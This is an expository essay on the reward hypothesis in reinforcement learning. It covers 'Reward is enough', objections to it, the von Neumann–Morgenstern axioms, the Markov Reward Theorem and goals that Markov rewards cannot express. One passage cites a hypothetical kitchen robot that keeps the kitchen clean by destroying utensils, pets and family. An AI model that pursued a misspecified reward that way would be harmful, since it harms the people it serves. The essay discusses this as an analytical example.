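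Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a tree search suited to games with alternating turns, and a network that turns board positions into move probabilities. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, and Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly. In the interview with Hanson, Sutton answers this kind of objection by saying that reward is enough to specify the problem and was never meant to be the solution. That is a fair defense of the claim that maximizing reward requires these abilities. But the paper also conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error will acquire them in practice, and the built-in help matters for that claim. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need.

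What an agent learns by maximizing reward also depends heavily on its environment. In the puddle grid, it only has to memorize five moves. McGill University lecture slides on *Reward is enough* call the paper a thought experiment and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. They add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough. Even a rich environment isn't sufficient, because the learner has limits too. Real squirrels have been hungry in forests for a very long time without learning to farm nuts.

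### Several aims and risk in one number

The paper spends little space on the worry that one number can't hold everything. It treats problems with several objectives as special cases in which the reward is a weighted combination:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

The puddle grid already works this way, with a weight of 10 on arriving and −1 on getting wet. Someone still has to choose the weights. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue in a reply that a scalar reward is not enough. For goals that people can recognize but nobody can write down, the original paper suggests letting people supply the reward, for example with a thumbs-up.

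Risk aversion can be handled the same way. In one version of the grid, the wet route returned 9 three times out of four and 5 otherwise, an average of 8, while the detour always returned 7.29. A cautious designer can replace the original rewards with a single undiscounted reward at the end of the run: 1 if the original return would have been 9, 0.8 if 7.29, and 0 if 5. The detour now returns 0.8 and the wet route averages 0.75, so an agent that maximizes its average return takes the detour. However, the new reward depends on the whole run, and the agent's current cell doesn't show whether it got wet on the way.

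### The charge of circularity

In TechTalks, Roitblat mainly objects that the argument is circular. As he summarizes it, reward maximization produces intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward maximization is how success at achieving them is measured. Reward maximization then both defines intelligence and explains it. Roitblat compares this to the character in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

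He also thinks that explanations by reward are too easy to supply after the fact, as Noam Chomsky complained about Skinner in 1959. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting prompted that response in the past. But if the person had said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", Skinner would have explained it the same way.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a similar point about economics. The typical innovator can expect a reward close to zero or slightly negative. A defender of reward maximization can count a sense of calling and personal fulfillment as reward until the total is positive, but Glukhov argues that it then seems impossible to identify what entrepreneurs maximize or how they know they are maximizing it. He also cites crime, which persists although typical criminals earn less over a lifetime than they could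 have earned legally. This is evidence that criminals don't maximize income, but much weaker evidence that they don't maximize reward, since they may care about other things or discount the future steeply.

Glukhov's best example is the kitchen robot, which could keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. This robot has a badly chosen reward, like the soccer player that keeps touching the ball, and a badly chosen reward doesn't count against the reward hypothesis. The example is a bigger problem for *Reward is enough*, which says that a robot maximizing cleanliness "must" have the listed abilities. A robot that has destroyed the family can keep the kitchen clean without being tactful with children.

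### What could count against it

The circularity charge is correct about the word "intelligence". If intelligence means skill at maximizing reward, then good reward maximizers are intelligent by definition. But researchers can recognize perception, language or planning without mentioning reward, so whether maximizing reward produces them is a question of fact. An agent that became very good at collecting pebbles in a rich world without perceiving or planning anything would count against the claim. In practice a failed experiment would settle little, because defenders could blame the learning algorithm or say that the world was too simple, and the paper doesn't specify how rich the world must be.

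The claim that a particular animal or person maximizes a particular reward is easier to test. Suppose an agent goes through the puddle when the dry detour takes four moves, but takes the detour when it takes six. At γ = 0.9, the first choice implies a penalty of at most 1.71 for getting wet and the second a penalty of at least 3.10, so no fixed penalty explains both. A defender of the claim could add a reward for long walks, but then the agent should dawdle elsewhere too, which an observer can check. The claim becomes unfalsifiable only if its defenders may add a new reward term whenever a prediction fails.

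Sutton's hypothesis concerns goals, so a counterexample would be a clear and sensible goal that no reward expresses. The circular preferences over jobs are a poor candidate, because it is doubtful that they amount to a goal. But if defenders dismissed every counterexample for that reason, they would turn the hypothesis into a definition of "goal".

Economists have a similar problem with the theory that people maximize expected utility. No single purchase refutes it, because the theory doesn't specify what people value. Economists can still use it to identify inconsistent patterns of choice and work out the consequences of given values. The reward hypothesis is probably most useful in the same way, as an organizing assumption. Sutton comes close to this view in AIhub's interview, where he places reinforcement learning at the first of the neuroscientist David Marr's levels, which concerns what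 a system computes and why, rather than the algorithms it uses. An organizing assumption can still be a bad one if it hides something important about people's actual goals.

### Rewards from measured consequences

By 2025 the advocates were asking where a useful reward would come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is approaching the limits of the human data it has relied on, and that future agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

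Silver and Sutton criticize current language models for relying on rewards from what they call human prejudgment, in which an expert rates an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe after reading it, whereas a "grounded" reward would come from someone who ate the cake. Silver and Sutton think prejudgment limits performance, since an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They list dozens of measurable alternatives, including exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and hunger.

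They concede that maximizing any one of these signals doesn't seem to produce an assistant that people can steer. They propose letting a neural network compute the reward. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, selects and combines the relevant signals, and outputs one number. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to adjust the network.

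Suppose the network starts by giving 1 point per thousand steps and 0.5 points per hour of sleep. A day with 16,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 18.5, while a day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 14, so the agent pushes the user toward the first. The user complains of exhaustion, and the feedback raises the weight on sleep to 3. The first day now scores 31 and the second scores 34, so the agent pushes the user toward the second.

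Learning therefore happens on two levels. The agent maximizes the network's output, and the network changes to raise the user's satisfaction. Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for reward functions had the same structure, with evolutionary fitness in place of satisfaction. Silver and Sutton note that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's real reward and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that helps the agent earn it. Either way, the agent maximizes a scalar, so the proposal stays within the reward hypothesis. The emphasis has changed since 2021, when the pebble example suggested that almost any reward could produce intelligence. An assistant needs a reward that fits what its user wants, and Silver and Sutton expect people to find it by trial and error.

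The authors believe this would also make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes the plan on this point.

### Whether language models have goals

Sutton goes further than the joint essay and denies that language models have goals. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so training on human text can't supply prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is right.

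This fits a model trained only to predict text. Patel pointed out that developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models, and that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that models working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and that they have "in some way" been given that goal. He said mathematics differs from the physical world because the consequences of an assumption can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its physical actions from experience.

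Sutton's concession is larger than he made it sound. He also told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, so a reward for correct proofs is as good as one for nuts or checkmate. By that standard, developers give a language model a goal whenever they train it with a reward. Sutton's looser view from 2016 supports the same conclusion, since people often find it useful to describe a model working on a long task as trying to finish it. His stronger objection is that a deployed model does not keep learning from what happens to it. That may be a serious limitation, but it does not mean the model lacks a goal.

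Both men have since founded companies based on these ideas. Sutton started Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The name recalls his Oak architecture, which has the reward hypothesis as one of its three core principles, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls having a goal "a central part of the mind" and says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence.

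Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). One of its backers, the UK state fund Sovereign AI (2026), describes the aim as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves, beyond the limits of human data. If either company succeeds, that will be good evidence that reward can drive the growth of intelligence. It would not settle whether every goal can be expressed as a reward, because a company can choose to pursue only goals that can be.

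## When a goal can be written as a reward

In 2023, Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney turned the reward hypothesis into a theorem: a Markov reward expresses a goal exactly when the preferences that make up the goal satisfy five axioms. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four of these in the 1940s, for gambles of any kind. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which is about time.

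### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

These axioms apply to preferences over gambles, in which each outcome has a known probability. A sure outcome counts as a gamble in which that outcome has probability 1.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other. Someone offered an apple or a banana may prefer either one or like them equally, but can't have no view.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice. The person who chose between jobs in a circle violates this.
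- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third gamble doesn't change which is better. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. Then they must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who likes chocolate best, then apples, then bananas must have a break-even point, a chance of chocolate (with a banana otherwise) that they like exactly as much as a sure apple.

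Economists were slow to accept independence, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a good argument for it, in which the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, the person gets chocolate whichever toss they choose. If it shows heads, they get the apple or the banana, and they prefer the apple. So they have a reason to choose the toss with the apple and no reason to choose the other.

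Continuity fails for anyone who considers some outcome so bad that no prize could justify any chance of it. A single number is not enough to represent such preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner, in which each outcome gets a list of numbers and the lists are compared in dictionary order, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Completeness is also disputed, because some values seem incomparable.

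The utility theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. This means that u ranks gambles as the preferences do, and that the utility of a gamble is the expected utility of its outcomes. If every utility is multiplied by the same positive number, or the same constant is added to each, the resulting function still represents the same preferences.

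The standard proof assigns a utility to each outcome by finding a gamble that the person likes exactly as much. For example, chocolate might have a utility of 1 and a banana a utility of 0. If the person likes a sure apple exactly as much as a 60% chance of chocolate and a 40% chance of a banana, the apple has a utility of 0.6. A fair coin toss between chocolate and a banana has a utility of 0.5, so the person should choose the apple over the toss.

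Independence explains why averaging works. The person likes an apple as much as a 60% chance of chocolate, so independence lets us replace the apple with that chance in a fair toss between an apple and chocolate. The total chance of chocolate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is the average of the values of chocolate (1) and the apple (0.6).

### A reward that depends on the whole history

In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are histories. If someone's preferences over gambles between histories satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and one can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already yields a reward. Let t be a transition, meaning one observation and the action that the agent takes. The reward for t after the history h is the change in utility that it brings:

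r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. Suppose a walker on the puddle grid minds getting wet shoes but doesn't mind stepping in more puddles once their shoes are wet. Having wet shoes lowers the utility by 2, reaching the goal raises it by 10, and time doesn't matter. The reward is then −2 for the first puddle, 0 for any later puddle and +10 for the goal. A walk through two puddles to the goal has a total reward of 8, which equals its utility.

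Sutton's sentence doesn't require a Markov reward, so the reward hypothesis, taken literally, holds for every goal that satisfies the four axioms. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) states the same equivalence for interactions of limited length.

However, this kind of reward can be useless in practice. Computing it may require complete memory of the past, which Bowling and colleagues note may be more than any limited agent or observer has. With four actions, there are over a million possible sequences of ten moves, and each could have its own utility. The rewards then only split that utility across the steps. Adding up rewards also loses its main practical advantage, because Bellman's method requires that a state's value not depend on how the agent reached it.

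### Deriving temporal γ-indifference

A Markov reward gives each transition t a fixed number r(t). Bowling and colleagues also give each transition its own discount factor γ(t). Writing t·h for t followed by the history h, the utility must then have the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Now compare two continuations, A and B, after the same transition t. The reward r(t) appears in both utilities and cancels:

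u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

So putting t first must multiply the difference in utility between any two continuations by the same factor. The four axioms don't guarantee this, because they treat "puddle, then goal" and "goal" as unrelated items. An extra axiom must connect them. It has to be a condition on preferences, since utilities only represent preferences, and people can say which of two gambles they prefer but can't directly report a difference in utility.

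Bowling and colleagues solve this by translating differences in utility into coin tosses. Start with the claim that A is better than B by as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Move the negative terms to the other side and halve everything:

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, so the left side is the utility of a fair coin toss between A and D, and the right side is the utility of a fair coin toss between B and C. The claim about differences therefore means that someone likes the two tosses equally.

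If A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D, the same steps work with a weighted coin. Instead of halving, divide by 1 + α:

[1/(1 + α)] u(A) + [α/(1 + α)] u(D) = [1/(1 + α)] u(B) + [α/(1 + α)] u(C)

For the comparison of continuations, replace A and B with t·A and t·B, replace C and D with A and B, and replace α with γ(t). The result is temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the person likes these two gambles equally:

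- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, the coin is fair. Suppose a toss decides whether someone sees a great film or a poor one, and a traffic jam will delay one of the two. The chance of hitting the jam is one half whichever film it delays, and the axiom requires the person not to care which one that is.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

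According to the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences over gambles between histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have a utility function of the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor.

To derive the formula from the axioms, let r(t) be the utility of the transition t on its own, and apply temporal γ-indifference with A = h and B the empty history. Multiplying out the probabilities gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. To derive the axioms from the formula, r(t) cancels as before and the remaining steps are reversed.

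The theorem makes the discount part of the goal. Engineers often choose a discount factor because it helps learning, but here the preferences determine γ(t), and in principle one could measure it. In the puddle grid with the original penalty of 1, one puddle has utility −1 and two in a row have −1.9, so γ = 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from histories of at most two transitions, so it doesn't have to query preferences over every possible history.

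A case from the same grid satisfies the new axiom. Let A be a step to the goal, worth 10, and let B be a dry move followed by the goal, worth 9. If a puddle comes first, they are worth 8 and 7.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9, as the axiom requires. The coin lands heads with probability 1/1.9, or 10/19.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle before A | Puddle, goal: 8 | Dry move, goal: 9 | 8.47 |
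| Puddle before B | Puddle, dry move, goal: 7.1 | Goal: 10 | 8.47 |

The walker who minds only the first puddle breaks the axiom. While the walker's shoes are dry, a dry move is better than a puddle by 2. After a puddle, the two are equally good, so γ(puddle) would have to be 0. But reaching the goal is better than a dry move by 10 both before and after a puddle, so γ(puddle) would also have to be 1. The walker's goal is sensible and satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but no Markov reward on the grid's cells and moves expresses it.

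Combining two ordinary goals can also violate the axiom. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two totals. A single day of play is better than a day of work. But after a day of play, a day of work adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while another day of play adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Work is now better, and multiplying the original values of work and play by the same factor between 0 and 1 could not produce this reversal.

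The agent's best plan is to play once and then work forever, for a total of 3.20. But if it makes a new plan each morning, it always plays today and postpones work until tomorrow. It ends up with 1.00, less than the 3.00 from always working. Each goal satisfies the axiom on its own, so the failure comes from adding goals with different discounts.

### Earlier results on discounting and memory

The theorem builds on *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which asked whether a fixed discount factor suits goals in general. One simple reason to doubt it is that an hour on a train should presumably discount what follows by more than a walk across the platform, even if each is one step for the agent. In Pitis's own example, a walker with three parallel paths along a cliff can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. For some reasonable-looking utilities,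 rewards that fit the walker's best plans rank two of the paths in the wrong order under every fixed discount factor below 1.

Pitis used seven axioms, four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern type and three about planning, to derive a discount that depends on the state and action. One of the planning axioms, dynamic consistency, requires an agent's preferences today about tomorrow's plan to match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The work-and-play agent that keeps postponing work violates this axiom.

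Pitis allows the discount to exceed 1, provided that the distant future eventually counts for less. Learning to read music might have a discount above 1, because it could increase the difference between a good concert and a bad one. Earlier economists had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that many of these repetitions are impossible, and that a chess player doesn't need a view on a game that endlessly repeats the same pawn move. Bowling and colleagues keep γ(t) at 1 or below and require preferences over every finite history, including impossible ones.

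Pitis shows that for any fixed discount factor below 1, there is a reward under which the best policy stays best and has the correct value. But that reward can misrank the other policies, as can a reward for following a prescribed route.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh took a simpler approach three years later. They started from preferences over trajectories and added one condition at a time to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The table includes temporal γ-indifference for comparison.

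| Added condition | What it requires | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Any number |
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which continuation is better | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Each past step scales all differences by one factor from 0 to 1 | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) |
| Additivity | The past never changes how much better a continuation is | r(t) + u(h) |
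| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

In the last row, φ is a score for each state. Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole performance. Memorylessness still allows the multiplier m(t), so it doesn't guarantee the ordinary sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed a stronger condition, additivity, to remove the multiplier.

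Bowling and colleagues show that additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ = 1, and that memorylessness is equivalent to it if γ may be any nonnegative number. The second equivalence needs an exception for terminal events, such as the agent's death, after which no continuation is better than any other. Memorylessness as stated in 2022 doesn't allow this, and Shakerinava and colleagues added the exception in 2025. They also restated temporal γ-indifference for a single fixed discount factor, the most common case in practice. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) did the same.

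### The agent's goal and the designer's goal

So far the goal has concerned what the agent observes. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards that come from a designer, who has preferences over histories of their own observations. If those preferences satisfy the five axioms, a Markov reward on the designer's observations expresses them. The designer can also apply the discount before sending the reward, so that the agent only has to add up the rewards it receives. On the dry detour in the puddle grid, the designer would send 0, 0, 0 and 7.29.

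This makes a large difference for the walker who minds only the first puddle. A designer who can see the walker's shoes can send −2 for stepping in a puddle with dry shoes and 0 for stepping in one with wet shoes, which makes the reward Markov for the designer. An agent that sees only its current cell still gets −2 for one puddle and 0 for the next and can't tell why, so expressing the goal doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn it.

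How much the designer has to record depends on the goal. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory for tasks of fixed length. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every common plan for the future, and stay equivalent after any further step. By this test, the only extra fact the walker needs is whether the shoes are wet. A goal that depends on the past in a more complicated way could require a record almost as long as the history.

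### The objection from human irrationality

Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found many ways people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Choices over time can also violate temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but prefers the $100 once the 100 days have passed. If this person would always take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, then adding a 100-day wait to both options reverses the preference, which temporal γ-indifference forbids. If people's goals are whatever their choices reveal, then human goals don't fit the theorem.

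Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behavior that pursues it. Someone who wants to save money but spends it on impulse has failed at a goal, which doesn't show that the goal was incoherent. Pitis similarly regards violations of rationality as a necessary result of people's limited ability to think things through.

This answer is good when people regret their choices or would correct them on reflection, but weaker when they understand the axiom and still reject it. Pitis later questioned whether preferences over trajectories should satisfy independence at all, because people often consider what could have happened when they judge what did happen. The answer also makes goals harder to identify. If choices are unreliable evidence of what someone wants, a reward learned from them may include the person's mistakes along with the goal.

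### Whether the theorem settles the hypothesis

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". Bowling and colleagues, who proved the theorem, are more careful and write that their work will not end in "a simple affirmation or refutation". Given their definitions, the theorem settles which preferences a Markov reward can express. But Sutton's hypothesis is about all goals, and the theorem can't show that all goals are preferences of this kind.

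The theorem covers rankings of gambles between finite histories, while the hypothesis concerns agents that may run forever. To connect them, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural view but "just one choice" among several.

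This choice means that complete preferences over histories can still leave some policies unranked. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy's total alternates forever between 1 and −1 while another's stays at 0. Neither is ahead from some point on, so neither counts as at least as good as the other. Goals and rewards still match, because the rewards leave the same policies unranked.

It is also unclear whether independence should apply to an agent's own random choices. Many algorithms give agents an "entropy bonus" for keeping their choices random. Suppose an agent picks at random between two actions worth 1 each. Independence implies that its position is worth 1, but a standard bonus makes it worth 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) reconciles the two by applying independence only to chance events in the environment. The bonus then represents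 the value of being able to choose. On this view, whether entropy bonuses violate the axiom depends on whether the designer also applies it to the agent's choices.

A goal that fails the axioms can still have a best policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a goal with an unacceptable event, where any plan that risks the event ranks below every plan that doesn't, and only the size of the risk matters among the risky plans. This goal violates continuity. It also violates independence, because a preference between two safe outcomes disappears once each comes with the same chance of the event. No reward expresses the goal, but Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a best policy can still exist and that equations similar to Bellman's can characterize it.

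A year after the theorem, Abel and colleagues argued in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. David Abel also co-wrote the paper that presented the theorem.

The axioms restrict goals to very different degrees. Temporal γ-indifference is mostly a condition on how much the state records, and a designer can often satisfy it by recording more, as with the wet shoes. Recording more doesn't help with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because they already apply to whole histories. Someone who has no view on how two histories compare, or who would refuse even the smallest chance of a disaster whatever the benefit, still violates them. A defender of the hypothesis then has to argue that such a person is making a mistake, but the theorem assumes this claim about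 rationality and can't prove it.

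## Goals that depend on history, risk or missed possibilities

A 2022 workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argues that three classes of natural goals refute Sutton's claim: goals that balance several objectives, goals that avoid risk, and goals about what the agent could have done. Its proofs concern scalar Markov rewards, which Sutton's statement doesn't require, so they don't prove everything the title claims. But agents learn much more easily from Markov rewards, so it matters which goals such rewards can't express.

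### Alice, Bob and the two doors

Abel and colleagues approach the problem through a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and can convey it to Bob only through a Markov reward. She has to take the environment as it is, including its states and its discount factor. Her task can take one of three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses it if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start and every other policy has a lower one.
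- An ordering of policies. Alice might pick out a few great policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

For each form, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, and one small example covers all three forms. It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. In a concrete version, a robot called Bob walks back and forth between a left door and a right door, starting at the left, and either locks or opens each door it comes to. Alice wants one door locked and the other open, and she doesn't mind which.

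Let a and b be the rewards for locking and opening the left door, and c and d the rewards for locking and opening the right door. The return of each policy is the amount in the table times 1/(1 − γ²).

| Left door | Right door | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Open | Yes | a + γd |
| Open | Lock | Yes | b + γc |
| Lock | Lock | No | a + γc |
| Open | Open | No | b + γd |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, v. The returns of the unacceptable policies then also add up to 2v, and neither can exceed v, so each must equal v. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal. This happens because the reward at the right door can't depend on what Bob did at the left door. Abel and colleagues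 report that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't remove the problem.

Alice could ask only that every acceptable policy have a higher return than every unacceptable one, without requiring the acceptable policies to tie. That still fails here, because the two sums are equal. The weaker standard can be met if she instead wants at least one door locked. With a reward of 1 for locking and 0 for opening, the three acceptable policies have returns proportional to 1, γ and 1 + γ, and leaving both doors open has a return of 0. But Bob will then lock both doors, even though Alice did not prefer that to locking just one.

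No Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If always going left and always going up are both optimal from every cell, then so is zigzagging between them. Likewise, no Markov reward can make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would do just as well.

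If Bob always starts in the same cell, a reward can favor straight runs by rewarding upward moves only in the cells above the start, leftward moves only in the cells to its left, and so on. But then what Bob would do in cells off those lines doesn't affect the return. Abel and colleagues give a minimal version of this problem, in which Bob never reaches the second of two states, so no reward can favor one policy over another for its action there. People sometimes have such preferences, though one of Pitis's axioms excludes them. For example, an employer may want a night guard who would call the fire department, even if no fire ever breaks out.

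### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether a reward can express a given task. For any policy, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is then

V = Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

The policy and the environment determine ρ, so the rewards are the only unknowns, and "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, can search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest margin ε. If that margin is above 0, the program returns a reward that expresses the task, and otherwise no such reward exists.

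For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one, and a series that enters or leaves the acceptable set has to pass through the fringe. In the two-door example, no reward passes this test, because lock–open beats open–open only if a exceeds b by a positive margin, while open–lock beats lock–lock only if b exceeds a by a positive margin.

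If the rewards must come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, the test becomes NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient method. The program can also search for one reward that works in several environments, but there may not be one, even if each environment has a reward that works there. Suppose the task is to press button A in room 1 and button B in room 2. In one building, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room, so an agent that does the task ends up in room 1. In another building the buttons have the opposite effects, and the agent ends up in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room can't favor room 1 in the first building and room 2 in the second. Rewarding the button presses would solve this case, but Abel and colleagues suspect that there are similar cases where no single reward of that kind works either.

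To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the sets grew larger, and especially as the policies within a set became less alike. The share was higher under the relaxed standard. Abel and Ho later summarized the theory as saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set. This is slightly too strong, because a reward can express every set in an environment with one state and two actions. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but the sets were drawn at random rather than chosen for a purpose, so the shares are weak evidence of how often a designer will want such a task.

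A further experiment used a four-by-three grid with a flag and a fire, where Bob slips sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Under both, when Bob is next to the fire, he chooses a move that can't lead into it and relies on slipping to make progress. Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy with the reward from the linear program, but with an ordinary reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that differed slightly from Alice's. The faster learning is unsurprising, because the constructed reward already contained a lot of knowledge about what to do. The mismatch is more informative, because +1 and −1 imply less caution than Alice wanted, even though they look like a natural way to write "reach the flag and avoid the fire".

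### Caution about risk

An agent that maximizes its average return prefers a coin toss that returns 11 or nothing to a guaranteed 5. Economists usually model caution with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. To make the agent cautious, a designer might look for a new Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the old return.

The reward hypothesis runs into trouble when the right choice depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose the designer values the square root of the undiscounted total, and the agent can take a certain 4 or toss a coin for 9 or nothing.

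| Collected so far | Value of the sure 4 | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | (√9 + √0)/2 = 1.5 |
| 16 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | (√25 + √16)/2 = 4.5 |

The agent should play safe when it has nothing and gamble when it has 16. A Markov reward can't produce this behavior if the agent's state is the same in both cases, because the best action under a Markov reward depends only on the state.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. The relationship between the two returns must therefore be linear, which excludes the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions that economists commonly use.

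To see why, let the discount factor γ be 0.5 and suppose a step can be worth 0, 0.75 or 1. Taking the middle step forever returns 0.75/(1 − 0.5) = 1.5. Taking the best step twice and then the worst step forever also returns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Any new reward that keeps sequences in the same order must also give these two equal returns. If it still gives 0 for the worst step and 1 for the best, it must give 0.75 for the middle one. The same argument works for any middle value, because sequences of best and worst steps behave like binary digits and can produce every return between the lowest and the highest. When γ is below 0.5, there are gaps between the returns of such sequences and the proof no longer works, but designers almost always use discount factors well above 0.5.

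The theorem considers all sequences, including ones that can't happen in a particular environment. If only one route leads to each state, as in a tree, the state shows what happened before, and a designer can transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the resulting reward would produce different behavior in other environments.

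### Keeping a way back

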